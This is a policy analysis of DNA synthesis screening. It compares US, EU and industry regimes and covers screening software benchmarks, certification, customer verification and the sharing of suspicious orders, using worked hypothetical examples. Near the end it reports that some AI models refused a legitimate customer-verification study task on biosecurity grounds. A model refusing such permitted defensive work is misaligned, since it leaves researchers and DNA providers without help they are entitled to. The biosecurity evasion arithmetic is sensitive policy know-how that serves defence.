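| Who is bound | Recipients of federal life-science money and, through them, their suppliers | Companies supplying the EU market, whoever pays | Nobody; addresses suppliers and buyers | Providers that have made voluntary commitments |
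| Orders and sequences | 50 or more nucleotides; list and algorithm kept by NIST | Sequences of concern under common EU rules | Suppliers should check for sequences of concern | IGSC members follow the consortium's protocol |
| Customer checks | Required | Would be required | Recommended | Part of the IGSC protocol |
| Benchtop machines | New machines must refuse unauthorized jobs | Covered | Covered | Buyers must register any equipment on the control list |
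| Records and reports | At least eight years; reports to federal authorities | Suspicious transactions reported to national authorities | Recommended | Left largely to providers |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, False Claims Act | Left to member states | None | None specific to screening |

On paper, NSTM-6 has the most demanding verification system, but the EU proposal would reach more buyers because it would apply regardless of the source of funding.

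### One provider in three markets

A fictional DNA company in the Netherlands has three customers: an American university with a federal grant, a German vaccine company and a British start-up. In this example, it is late 2027, NSTM-6 is in full force and the EU has adopted the Commission's proposal.

Much of the work is the same for all three. The company has to compare the sequence with known sequences of concern, identify the customer and record its decision. One team can do this with one computer system. The company has no legal duty to screen the British start-up's order, but exempting it would save little, and the company would have to explain the exemption if something went wrong.

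The American and European rules may define a sequence of concern differently. The easiest solution is to examine every order that either rule covers. In an invented example, the company receives 10,000 orders a year and each rule flags 200 of them, including 120 that both flag. Its staff must then examine 280 orders instead of 200. At the $14 per human check that IFP cites for customer reviews, the 80 extra cases would cost $1,120. A modest difference between the lists is therefore affordable, but 80 customers would wait longer for DNA that one of the two governments considers harmless.

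Proof of compliance could cost much more. For the American order, the company needs a NIST-verified screener and a place on the American list of suppliers. European regulators would not have to accept either as evidence. If the EU sets up its own tests, the company or its screening service may have to pass both the American and European tests, even if they measure almost the same thing. Hopkins recommends aligning American requirements with ISO standards, which include ISO 20688-2 for DNA suppliers. If the US and the EU both based their tests on that standard, the company could at least reuse its documents.

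Reporting flagged orders creates a legal conflict. Suppose the American university's order is flagged and the screener sends the customer's details to the FBI. The EU's data protection law applies to the Dutch company even when its customer is American. The law restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU, and a foreign authority's demand does not by itself justify one. The company may be able to use an exception or an agreement between governments, but it needs to know which before an urgent case arises. Using a screener in the United States could raise the same issue for every order that includes personal details, not just flagged ones.

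A smaller problem is how long companies must keep records. The American policy requires them to keep records for at least eight years, while European law generally allows them to keep personal data only as long as they need it. An American requirement does not count as a legal obligation under European data protection law, so a company subject to both would have to justify the eight years on other grounds, such as its legitimate interest in selling to American grantees. It could also store names separately from sequences and decisions to limit the amount of personal data involved. The EU could solve this by setting the same period in its own law.

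The company would face a further complication if it also sold benchtop synthesizers. A machine in Boston must get authorization from a screener that NIST has verified, while one in Munich might have to follow a European rule. The manufacturer can configure the machine for the buyer's country at the time of sale. But laboratories move and resell equipment, so the machine or its software would need a way to detect which country it was in and whose authorization it needed.

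## Agreeing what to screen for and testing whether screening works

The Dutch company's work would be simpler if the United States and the EU agreed on which sequences to look for and accepted the same test of its software. Neither agreement is easy to reach, because screening software has to predict what a piece of DNA might do from its sequence alone, and biologists often do not know.

### From order to decision

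The vaccine group's order shows how sequence screening works. The group sends its provider a file containing genes for several versions of a Rift Valley fever protein. The provider then takes four steps:

1. Software reads the file and divides each gene into short overlapping stretches.
2. The software compares these stretches, and the proteins they could encode, with reference sequences from dangerous and harmless organisms.
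3. It sorts the matches by relevance. A stretch may match a pathogen only because nearly every living thing has a similar gene. The software clears the matches that it can explain in this way and flags the rest.
4. A trained person reviews the flagged sequences and decides which of them are sequences of concern.

The reviewer would probably need only a few minutes for this order, because Rift Valley fever virus is on the main control lists and the group has said what the genes are. The provider would then check whether the group has a legitimate use for them.

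Companies and governments have long disagreed about how much of the screening to leave to software. In 2010 the US health department recommended a "Best Match" rule, which classified a sequence by its single closest match. IGSC members instead had a person read the full list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. A single-match rule is easy for companies in different countries to apply consistently, but a person who reads the whole list may notice a worrying match in second place. The department acknowledged the criticism but thought clear criteria for when a person should step in would be hard to write.

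Screening programs also start from different presumptions. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues, 2024) describes some programs that treat a sequence as a concern until it is cleared, flagging anything that meaningfully resembles a controlled organism. Others flag a sequence only if its closest match is a controlled pathogen and they cannot confidently clear it. The better choice depends partly on the business, because a company that makes huge numbers of short fragments at a low margin cannot afford to investigate many of them, while a company with a few expensive orders can.

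### Why false flags decide the cost

Suppose that a provider receives 100,000 orders a year, of which 10 deserve refusal. Its software flags 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they show a problem that any provider will face:

- Dangerous orders flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so 9 or 10
- Harmless orders flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000
- Share of flags that are real: 9.5 / 1,009.4 = about 0.9%

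Reviewers would have to examine more than 100 flagged orders to find one that should be refused. The screening software makes few mistakes, but harmless orders outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to one, so most of the orders it flags would be harmless.

The next table shows what happens if the provider improves its software, assuming that a review takes two hours on average. Wheeler and colleagues report that fully investigating a single unclear sequence can take several hours and requires knowledge of microbiology, biochemistry and toxicology.

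| Dangerous orders flagged | Harmless orders flagged | Flags a year | Share of flags that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | about 1,010 | 0.9% | about 2,000 hours |
| 99% | 1% | about 1,010 | 1.0% | about 2,000 hours |
| 95% | 0.1% | about 110 | 8.7% | about 220 hours |

Catching a larger share of dangerous orders hardly changes the cost, while reducing false flags from 1% to 0.1% saves almost 90% of the reviewers' time. A provider therefore has a strong commercial reason to work on false flags first, even though one missed order could do far more damage than many wasted hours. This is a good argument for a public standard with a minimum detection rate.

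False flags are also a safety problem. Wheeler and colleagues warn that a reviewer who sees too many of them may tire and clear a dangerous order by accident.

The example also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. A program that cleared every order would be right 99.99% of the time but catch no dangerous ones. A useful test has to report both the share of dangerous sequences that the software flags, called sensitivity, and the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

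### What a common standard has to settle

A standard can define sequences of concern by organism or by biological function. An organism list is easy to agree on because many governments already coordinate their export lists. But most of a pathogen's genes have routine functions that have little to do with disease, and a strict list rule treats all of its genes alike. The American framework of 2024 allowed exceptions. For example, according to the Center for Health Security, a provider could identify "exempted sequences", which came from a listed organism but posed no known risk, though someone still had to decide which genes qualified.

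The US health department's broader definition, summarized in ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, depends on whether a sequence contributes to disease or toxicity, so it leaves out harmless genes from listed organisms. This is hard to judge because it requires knowing what a gene does. Wheeler and colleagues point out that many harmless microbes living in close contact with a host use genes much like those of pathogens, for instance to attach to cells or reduce the immune response. The same kind of gene may therefore contribute to disease in one organism but not in another.

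The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US nonprofit partnership of companies and researchers, called in its *NASS response to EO 14292* (2025) for the definition to expand beyond lists of organisms within 18 months, or by about May 2027. Gene Godbold and colleagues argued for a narrower version in the journal *Applied Biosafety* in 2025, saying the term should cover only sequences with a demonstrated role in disease. Their version would reduce false flags, but it would also clear every gene that nobody has studied.

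A standard also needs a minimum sequence length for screening, which now differs between national rules. Lowering the minimum covers more orders but gives reviewers more unclear cases, because related organisms inherit many of the same stretches from a common ancestor, and a short stretch contains fewer clues about which organism it came from or what it does. Chance matches are a smaller problem, since there are about 10^30 possible sequences of 50 nucleotides and unrelated organisms will rarely share one by accident.

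The reference sequences need regular updates. The public databases were not built for regulators, and scientists sometimes submit sequences under the wrong organism's name or include pieces that a laboratory has added. New findings about a gene can also take a long time to reach the curated databases that screening programs use. Frequent updates correct these problems, but they make it harder to establish later which version of the references a provider's software used to clear an order. States could require dated versions and give every provider a deadline, perhaps a month, to install each new one.

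Finally, states need to share screening references without publishing a catalogue of hazards. The names of controlled organisms are already public, but a database of the genes that make each organism dangerous is more sensitive. A provider only needs to know whether an order matches an entry, so it does not need to see the whole database. A central service could check orders, but providers would then have to send it their customers' confidential designs.

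### Standards and tools that already exist

The most widely negotiated standard is ISO 20688-2:2024, which covers producing gene fragments, genes and genomes and includes screening requirements. *Compounding asymmetries* describes it as the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening orders. An earlier part of the series covers shorter pieces, and a third part on standardized sequence screening is under consideration, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. ISO committees normally review a standard about every five years. A five-year cycle suits stable duties, such as having a screening procedure, but is far too slow for a list of sequences.

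The IGSC's protocol closely follows the US health department's voluntary guidance, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). The IGSC also maintains a database that sorts controlled organisms into 39 groups. Because the database draws on the lists of the Australia Group, the EU and the United States, it already gives companies a common starting point across several jurisdictions.

IBBIS offers the Common Mechanism, free screening software that any provider can use. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) introduces the software, which looks for sequences of concern, finds the closest matches among regulated pathogens, and identifies benign genes that a provider can clear. Experts from four continents helped develop the software. IBBIS hosts it in Switzerland so that providers elsewhere do not see it as the tool of one government.

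SecureDNA, another free service based in Switzerland, uses encryption to hide customers' designs from its servers and its database of hazards from DNA providers. The provider's computer encrypts short pieces of an order before sending them to SecureDNA's servers, which compare them with the encrypted database. The provider learns only about matches in its own order. But outsiders cannot search a secret database for gaps, so governments have to judge it by testing the service.

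None of these provides an agreed definition of a sequence of concern. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of companies, tool developers and other specialists, is trying to write one. According to a March 2026 summary, Beal and Alexanian's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) describes the consortium's approach, which sorts sequences into those software should flag, those it should clear, and those that are disputed or uncertain. Regulators could then enforce standards for the first two groups while research continues on the third. By September 2025, the consortium had released its first standards, which cover viruses with pandemic potential and regulated toxins.

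Beal and Alexanian argue that uncertainty makes companies oppose strict enforcement. A cautious provider may lose customers who think their orders are harmless, while a permissive one may face penalties if a government later disagrees. An explicit gray area protects a provider that makes a reasonable decision about a disputed sequence. They also want industry to lead because no government has built the capacity to assess risk sequence by sequence and because an overly strict rule in one country could encourage regulatory arbitrage.

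This is a practical way to start, but an industry group may be too willing to put difficult sequences in the uncertain category, since its members pay for false flags. Beal works for a company that develops screening software, and Alexanian was at IBBIS, so both have professional interests in the outcome. Governments could reduce the risk of overusing the uncertain category by taking part in decisions about these cases and setting deadlines for resolving the most important ones.

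### What four screening tools agreed on

An IGSC working group has measured how much existing screening tools agree. Before that, the closest thing to a shared test was a pair of sequence collections that the IGSC used for new members. *Testing Sequence Screening* (Beal, Carter, Clore and colleagues, 2022) described these collections as significantly out of date.

In 2023, four developers of screening tools screened the same sequences with their usual methods. The sequences came from three groups of controlled organisms: orbiviruses, which cause livestock diseases such as bluetongue; *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia; and *Coccidioides*, the fungus that causes valley fever. Wheeler and colleagues translated the results into "flag", "no flag" and "optional flag". "Optional flag" covered sequences that are unique to a regulated pathogen but have no clear link to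 disease and no known harmless function.

| Group | Sequences with consistent results | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Orbiviruses | 100% | The tools flagged 99.87% and cleared a few mislabeled or artificial entries |
| *Francisella tularensis* | 88.9% | More than a third of the consistent results were "optional flag" |
| *Coccidioides* | 98.4% | Nearly five-sixths of the consistent results were "optional flag" |

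The tools disagreed on 125 *Francisella* sequences, which Wheeler and colleagues sorted into 18 clusters. Two clusters contained disease-linked genes whose importance scientists still dispute, thirteen contained common genes that looked almost harmless but had unclear legal status, and three contained poorly described sequences. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how to interpret the law or handle missing information. A better algorithm would help little with the legal questions, which only regulators can resolve.

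Wheeler and colleagues present the results as a high degree of consistency, but the figures overstate how often the tools agreed. The researchers counted a sequence as a consistent "flag" if one tool flagged it and no other tool cleared it, even if the others were undecided. They also counted shared uncertainty as agreement. Of about 10,000 *Coccidioides* sequences, roughly 8,000 ended up as "optional flag". If one country's rule covered everything unique to a listed organism and another's required a proven role in disease, providers would have to flag all of these sequences in the first country but could clear nearly all of them in the second.

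According to the summary of Beal and Alexanian's article, experts already agree about the risk of roughly 76% of the sequences in the IGSC's test sets and dispute only 5%. The rest are too poorly studied to judge with confidence. The 76% is probably the better guide to how much states could now write into a common rule.

The working group also chose organisms with relatively simple family trees, so the other 36 groups may produce more disagreement. A full test would cover controlled organisms and their harmless relatives in every group, using both DNA and protein sequences, or 156 sets in all. Governments could help by ruling on the unclear genes and sharing their rulings. Exporters already ask national authorities whether particular sequences need a licence, but in 2024 the screening community had no way to share the rulings, so two companies could each wait for one on the same gene.

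### NIST's benchmarks

NIST built its own test from sequences of 200 nucleotides and sent it to tool developers without the answers. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) found that every tool had a sensitivity above 95% and an accuracy above 97%. Most disagreements involved a single tool and came from its definition of a sequence of concern or its method. This is stronger evidence than the IGSC comparison that the tools work on clear cases, because NIST had decided the right answers in advance, but it does not show how they perform on disputed sequences.

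Since August 2025 NIST has also run a monthly test for providers. IBBIS, SecureDNA and MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, distribute the test sets, each of which has 1,000 sequences. NIST's partners grade the results for 200 dangerous and 200 harmless sequences, and the other 600 are not scored. To pass, a provider needs a sensitivity above 95% and an accuracy above 75%. According to NIST, the median sensitivity was 96.75% and the median accuracy 97.88% as of July 2026.

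A provider must therefore flag at least 191 of the 200 dangerous sequences. If it flags exactly 191, it can still pass while wrongly flagging up to 90 (45%) of the 200 harmless ones. This leniency is sensible because the provider itself pays for most false flags. EBRC reports that industry generally supports the pass marks.

Passing a single test is weak evidence that a screening tool meets the standard if its true detection rate is close to the pass mark. A tool that would detect 94% of dangerous sequences in the long run has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing any one test by luck. If its provider took the test every month for a year, it would almost certainly pass at least once. Certifiers should therefore look at all of a provider's results over a period and ignore any request to submit only the best one.

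The monthly test is also limited as a way to verify screeners, which NSTM-6 requires NIST to do. Providers take part voluntarily, and those that volunteer are probably better than average. They label the sequences themselves, and NIST receives only anonymous results. NIST will need results tied to named screeners and some assurance that a company tested the same software it uses for real orders. It must also finish a new benchmark for 50-nucleotide sequences, because a screener that scores well on sequences four times as long may not do as well on these.

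### Testing the company as well as the software

Realistic orders test the whole process, including what employees do when the software flags something. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in such tests by 2030.

In June 2025, NIST ordered DNA for use as reference material in diagnostic tests, and the provider flagged a viral sequence and asked for more information about the customer. NIST then tried other providers. Of twelve orders in all, nine led to some follow-up before the provider supplied the DNA, and three went through without any. NIST gives three possible reasons for those three: the provider did not screen, its software classified the sequence as safe, or it noticed the sequence but recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. The last would be a good decision, but a tester who sees only that the DNA arrived cannot distinguish it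 from a screening failure, so an auditor also needs to read the provider's records.

According to *Compounding asymmetries*, other test orders have shown that voluntary screening is unreliable, even among companies that have promised to do it. Software scores alone are therefore a poor basis for trusting a provider in another country. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for independent assessors to audit providers and test how they handle both sequences and customers. NSTM-6 moves in that direction for suppliers to federally funded researchers.

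### One test for several states

Certification means that an independent body confirms that a screener or provider meets a standard. Mutual recognition means that one state accepts another's tests or certificates as equal to its own. If five states each tested the same 20 screeners, they would run 100 tests, which mutual recognition could reduce to 20. The savings would matter most to small providers and to states that cannot afford their own testing program.

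Governments do not appear to have made such an agreement for DNA screening, but there are precedents in other industries. The United States and the EU, for example, rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. They agreed on the principle in 1998 but completed the arrangement for human medicines only in 2019, after each had assessed the other's inspectors. If states want mutual recognition for screeners, assessing the testers will probably take longer than the technical work.

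Under an agreement, a European laboratory could test the Dutch company's screening software on a core set of sequences that the EU and the United States agree are dangerous or harmless. The United States would accept the result and require a short extra test only for sequences that its own rule covers. The EU would do the same for software tested in America. Neither side would have to give up its definition, and the extra tests would shrink as the definitions converged. The consortium's clear cases would be a natural core set, and EBRC's *Building International Best Practices For Robust Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a project to build international consensus, could help recruit states beyond the United States and Europe.

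Starting with software would be sensible, because the same version with the same settings produces the same result in Boston and Rotterdam. Certificates for whole providers are harder to transfer because they also cover record-keeping and customer checks, which depend on national law and on the documents available in each country.

Mutual recognition is seriously weakened if one state's tester is careless, because a poor screener can get its certificate there and use it in every other member state. Testers could guard against this by regularly examining the same screener with the same hidden questions and comparing their results. The agreement should also let any member quickly suspend recognition of another member's certificates without the others' agreement.

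States will also have to decide how much to demand of newcomers. *Compounding asymmetries* warns that providers in poorer countries may give up if the entry requirements assume the most advanced methods. Beal and Alexanian propose first requiring proof that a basic system exists and works, then stricter sequence and customer screening, and later continuous improvement. States could issue certificates at more than one level, as long as a basic certificate does not entitle a provider to sell the most sensitive sequences.

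### How certificates go stale

A certificate covers one version of the software and one set of reference sequences, as they were on the day of the test. Both can change within months. A provider may install an update that reduces false flags but also catches fewer dangerous sequences, or fail to install an update that everyone else has. Governments may add organisms to their lists or shorten the minimum length of sequence that must be screened, as the United States has just done.

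New design methods can also make an old test too easy. In October 2025, researchers reported that AI-redesigned sequences had exposed a gap in screening software, which suppliers then patched, according to Hindustan Times. A certificate issued before the patch would still have looked valid even though the test had not covered the gap, and a later one would be useful only if the provider had installed the patch. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to include AI-designed sequences in its tests.

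It is difficult to decide which sequences such a test should count as dangerous, because a designed protein may resemble a dangerous one but not function. NIST studied this using harmless proteins as substitutes and found that designs with a similar predicted structure did not necessarily keep the original's function. A program that flagged every structural resemblance could therefore raise many false alarms. Testers will need laboratory results on harmless substitutes to know which kinds of resemblance indicate that a protein works. NIST and its partners have shown that they can measure about 40,000 enzyme variants in just over two months, so the work is feasible.

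Certificates should therefore expire, probably after a year, and sooner if the software or the legal definition changes substantially. Between full tests, certifiers could send small sets of new sequences at short notice, much as NIST now does every month. Under mutual recognition, every participating state would have to learn of a failed test at once. Regulators and affected buyers should be told privately, to avoid publicizing a weak supplier.

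## Verifying customers and passing on suspicious orders

Good software can identify a sequence, but the provider still has to decide whether the customer should have it. In the vaccine project, a company in state C can easily recognize the viral genes but will find it harder to confirm that a research group in state A is what it claims to be.

Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared the American framework of 2024, the British guidance, the IGSC's latest protocol and ISO 20688-2. They found agreement on five practices:

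1. Providers check every customer, and check more thoroughly when an order contains a sequence of concern.
2. They verify the identity of all customers.
3. They verify the legitimacy of customers who order sequences of concern, mostly through their institution and research record.
4. They verify that these customers have a legitimate use for the particular sequence.
5. They find out whether the customer is the end user. If the customer is a reseller or other intermediary, somebody must check the end user too.

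The White House has since replaced the American framework, but its new policy keeps customer checks. According to CITI Program, suppliers must also retain records of their interactions with customers, so an auditor will be able to see what a supplier asked and which answers it accepted.

The four documents differ more on the evidence customers should provide. Only the British guidance and the IGSC protocol call for government-issued identification from people who order sequences of concern, and only the American and British documents call for details of the institution's biosafety oversight. The ISO document calls for neither. Two providers could therefore follow the same five practices but ask the vaccine group for different evidence.

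### What the provider in C can confirm

| Practice | What the provider can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered checks | The order contains genes from a listed virus, so the stricter checks apply | Whether A's law controls these particular genes |
| Identity | The researcher has valid identification and answers a video call | Who else will handle the DNA |
| Legitimacy | Her university lists her as staff, and she has published on the virus | How well the university supervises her work |
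| Legitimate use | Her description fits her publications and her grant | What she will do after delivery |
| Intermediaries | She is ordering for her own group, with delivery to a cloud laboratory in D | Whether the laboratory will use the DNA only for her experiment |

The check on legitimate use is probably the weakest. Providers told Carter and colleagues that customers often give their purpose as "research purposes". Even a detailed answer is hard to judge, because nobody is an expert on every pathogen. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess flagged sequences from several organisms and came away with "new appreciation for the other side".

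IBBIS, where two of the three authors work, wrote forms that rely less on the customer's own account. If a biosafety officer or similar professional at the customer's institution has approved the work, the provider does not need to make its own assessment of the planned use.

In the vaccine project, the university's biosafety officer, the funder that reviewed the proposal and A's licensing authority could each vouch for the group. The officer knows the project best, but approvals rarely list every person or sequence involved. The funder approved the work before the AI model had proposed any designs. A licence shows that the laboratory is allowed to hold the virus, but not that it needs these genes. The provider must also check that the person vouching is genuine, and it may not know which approvals A requires.

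Biosafety officers may not have time for this. Kevin Esvelt expects the new American policy alone to add greatly to their workload, as 王 reports. A signed digital approval that any provider could verify would save repeated phone calls. SecureDNA is piloting such a system, in which a biosafety officer's approval feeds directly into sequence screening.

Carter and colleagues find that practices for intermediaries are the least developed. In Brazil and India, for example, local resellers take orders, pass them to a manufacturer abroad and handle delivery, so the manufacturer may know nothing about the end user. The reseller is better placed to check. Under the US health department's guidance, as summarized by ASPR, providers and resellers should verify the recipients of sequences of concern, and everyone in the chain should record transfers. But a manufacturer can insist on this only if it knows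 that its customer is a reseller, and the IBBIS forms rely on the reseller to disclose that.

### A trial of AI-assisted checks

Much of customer screening consists of searching public records, which AI models can do quickly. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 41 customer profiles based on real researchers. The profiles covered 16 academics and 11 industry scientists with links to work on sequences of concern, 7 life scientists without such links, and 7 academics at institutions on a US government screening list, which covers sanctions and export restrictions. Each profile came with an invented order for a protein that someone might reasonably need for vaccine or drug research.

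The models had five tasks for each customer:

1. Confirm that the customer works at the stated institution.
2. Confirm that the institution is a genuine life-science organization.
3. Check that the customer's email domain belongs to it.
4. Look for the customer and the institution on sanctions lists.
5. Find earlier work related to the order.

Two of the study's authors, both experienced in this field, did the same tasks by hand, splitting the profiles between them. The best AI setup was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to the screening list and databases of researchers and publications. It correctly decided whether to raise a concern in 90.2% of cases, compared with 89.0% for the human reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI check took 2.5 minutes per customer instead of 15.6 and cost $1.18 instead of $14.04.

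The model's searches cost about 10 cents of the $1.18. The rest paid for a person to read the model's report and decide what to do with the order, which at the study's wage of $54 an hour allows about 72 seconds. A reviewer with so little time will mostly have to trust the report, and the study did not assess whether the final decisions were right.

The costs also leave out further correspondence with the customer. Acelas and colleagues cite a separate estimate of £73 for checking whether a customer whose order has been flagged is legitimate. If that is closer to the full cost, AI would save only a modest part of it.

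The accuracy results are encouraging, but the study had several limitations. With 41 profiles, it could reliably detect only differences of about 10 to 14 percentage points or more. The grader could see which decisions came from a model. The researchers had repeatedly refined the models' instructions, while the human reviewers got no specific training and might have improved with practice. One of the reviewers works for a company that makes screening software.

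The study's evidence is weakest on deception, which customer screening most needs to catch, because all 41 profiles described real people with a public record. In an additional test with one fabricated customer, eight of ten AI setups accepted a fictitious company as genuine, although they detected most of the other warning signs. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but the result supports the study's recommendation to use AI to gather information and leave the decision to a person.

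Unexpectedly, some leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused the task on biosecurity grounds, so the researchers left them out. AI developers may need to give verified DNA providers access to versions that will do this work.

### Researchers who are hard to verify

Both people and models find it easiest to verify researchers with a long public record, especially one in English. In the study, the models did best with European customers. They made more errors when checking Chinese customers' email addresses, failing to raise a required concern in 15% of checks, compared with under 5% elsewhere. This was mostly because they accepted personal addresses from otherwise reputable researchers.

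The fault may lie with either the models or the rule. Providers told Carter and colleagues that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, even when they work at well-established universities. A provider that refuses orders because of a personal address will turn away many honest customers.

Sanctions checks have similar problems. Many people share a name, and matching names across scripts is unreliable. Most countries have no sanctions list of their own. Some institutions appear on one country's list but not on another's, so providers in two countries could give the same researcher different answers without either making a mistake.

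In an early version of its forms, IBBIS assumed that every established institution had a formal process for approving biological work. Reviewers pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories do not, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur or by CEPI, a major funder of vaccine research. Under the current form, an institution without such a process can instead show at least two of the following: that it is a registered legal entity, that it provides biosafety oversight or training, that it has a life-science mission and is part of the scientific community, or that it holds an official approval for this kind of work.

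This should also help start-ups and community laboratories, which let members of the public do biology. A start-up keeping its product secret may have no publications, but it can show its registration and a permit. A community laboratory can show its safety training and its links with other scientists. But checking such documents takes longer than looking up a famous university, and a provider may decide that refusing a small order is cheaper.

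Strict checks could therefore shut out researchers in poorer countries, including some with the best reasons to order pathogen DNA. Rift Valley fever, for example, mainly affects Africa. If state A were Kenya, the vaccine group might work close to the outbreaks but have more trouble proving its legitimacy than a group in Boston.

Excluding such groups would also weaken security, because they would have to buy from providers that make fewer checks. Monrad and colleagues' four goals for 2030 include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers, as well as coverage and effectiveness.

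Carter and colleagues propose a minimum global baseline that specifies what providers must verify but accepts different evidence in different countries. It could require providers to follow up when a customer tries to remain anonymous, wants delivery to a home address or has a name that matches the UN sanctions list, which would give honest customers a chance to explain. Customer screening is not yet uniform enough for anyone to certify that a provider does it properly, and a baseline would give governments a standard to enforce.

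They make several practical suggestions as well:

- A shared database could record which approvals each country requires, so that a provider does not demand a licence that the customer's government does not issue.
- Researchers could link a verified identity to their ORCID number, an identifier that many scientists already have, and reuse it with every provider.
- Governments could name the exact sequences that need a licence, as France did for some genes in 2023.
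- Published case studies of legitimate customers in many countries could show providers what acceptable evidence looks like.

For poorer countries, an approval that researchers can reuse with any provider would probably help most, because they would have to prove their legitimacy only once. But if only American and European bodies can issue it, researchers elsewhere will still face the same difficulty when they apply for approval. Regional public health bodies or science academies could issue approvals in places where universities have no biosafety committee.

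For new providers in these countries, *Compounding asymmetries* recommends starting with basic identity checks and short checklists in plain language.

### Who learns of a refusal

Suppose the provider in C receives another order in the name of A's university, but the university's biosafety officer has never heard of the customer, so the provider refuses it. The authorities in A and C would want to know about the order, as would the university and any provider the customer tries next.

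Reporting suspicious orders was already one of the six duties of providers under the 2024 American framework (Center for Health Security, 2025). But *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that American guidance did not clearly define a suspicious order, so companies used their own definitions. According to NTI, the new policy requires both screeners and suppliers to report such orders.

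The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require companies to report suspicious transactions to a contact point in each member state. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) recommends a common decision procedure under which a provider accepts an order, denies it, asks for more information or refers it to the authorities. It also recommends legal protection for companies that report or refuse orders in good faith, and a way for customers to have a refusal reviewed.

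The American system will probably produce more and earlier reports, because a flag is enough to trigger one. The European trigger depends more on the provider's judgment, so it may miss cases in which a company is reluctant to report a customer. An American report goes to one national government. In the EU, a refusal in the Netherlands would help a provider in Germany only if the Dutch contact point passed it on and the German one issued a warning.

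Neither system, as these accounts describe it, guarantees that other providers will hear of a refusal, even in the same country.

### What sharing could achieve

A dangerous order is more likely to get through if providers keep their refusals private. Suppose that a randomly chosen provider stops such an order with probability 0.72, the earlier result for 80% coverage and 90% effectiveness. If a person tries up to three providers, none of which knows about the other attempts, the chance that all three stop the order is 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or 37%, so the chance that one of them lets it through is 63%. If the first refusal ended all further attempts, the person could succeed only at the first provider, and the chance would be 28%.

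The second figure is a best case, because providers that don't screen would probably ignore a warning. The table also includes a case in which, after a warning, the 80% of providers that screen all refuse the customer and the other 20% still fill the order.

| After the first refusal | Chance that one of three orders goes through |
|---|---|
| Nobody else learns of it | 63% |
| Providers that screen receive a warning and refuse | 54% |
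| All attempts end | 28% |

Warnings among companies would therefore help only a little at this level of coverage. Most of the possible gain depends on the authorities finding the person or the person giving up. If every provider screened with 90% effectiveness and acted on warnings, sharing them would reduce the chance from 27% to 10%, so sharing is no substitute for persuading more providers to screen.

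The calculation also assumes that providers make independent decisions, that a warning arrives before the next order and that the next provider recognizes the customer. Providers that use the same software will tend to make the same mistakes, so further attempts would add less to the customer's chance of success than the calculation implies. A warning that names a customer helps only if providers verify identities.

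### Privacy and competition law

A provider that wanted to warn a competitor about a suspicious customer today would have to consider several laws. Under the EU's data protection law, it would need a legal basis for sharing the customer's name and could share only what was necessary. The law also has special restrictions on data about criminal offences, which might apply to a list of people suspected of seeking dangerous DNA. If the competitor were outside the EU, the restrictions on transfers would apply too. In many countries, a wrongly accused customer could sue the provider for defamation.

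Sharing information about customers could breach competition law because the providers are rivals. They could use each other's customer lists to divide the market, and an agreement to refuse the same customer could look like an illegal boycott. Providers could reduce these risks by sending warnings through an independent body, leaving out prices and other commercial details, and deciding separately whether to serve a customer.

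Seltzer and colleagues at MITRE propose a "safe harbor" network to deal with these problems. Companies would send it information about orders and customers, and the law or an agreement would protect them from penalties for doing so. The network would look for patterns across providers, such as a customer who goes to another company after a refusal, and issue alerts. It would also show which sequences providers classify differently, which would help those trying to define sequences of concern.

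One proposed model for sharing information about suspicious orders is ASIAS, a program through which American aviation companies pool safety data. It shows that competitors can share sensitive information under agreed rules. But aviation companies mainly share data about their own operations, while DNA providers would share suspicions about their customers, who have their own interests to protect.

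The idea has political support in the United States. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a mechanism for providers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers, and the Senate bill would require screening across providers. Seltzer and colleagues warn that the network will work only if participation is high, and that companies will need strong incentives if participation is voluntary.

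An American safe harbor would not protect a Dutch company from a claim under European law, so an international network would need similar protection in every participating country. A more realistic first step is to have providers report to their own governments and let the governments exchange warnings, so that a company never has to send a customer's name abroad itself.

### What banks do

Rules against money laundering offer a working example. Banks must identify their customers, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to a national financial intelligence unit. These units can exchange information with foreign counterparts. The law generally protects banks that report in good faith and forbids them to tell the customer about the report. American banks may also share suspicions with each other under a legal safe harbor.

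*Compounding asymmetries* describes a proposal called "Know Your Scientist", which adapts these principles to biology by shifting attention from what a request contains to who is making it. For DNA orders, the most useful part of the banking model is probably the network of national units. The contact point in C could tell its counterparts in A and in other countries with DNA providers, and each could decide whom to warn. C could also withhold a name from a government that might mistreat the person.

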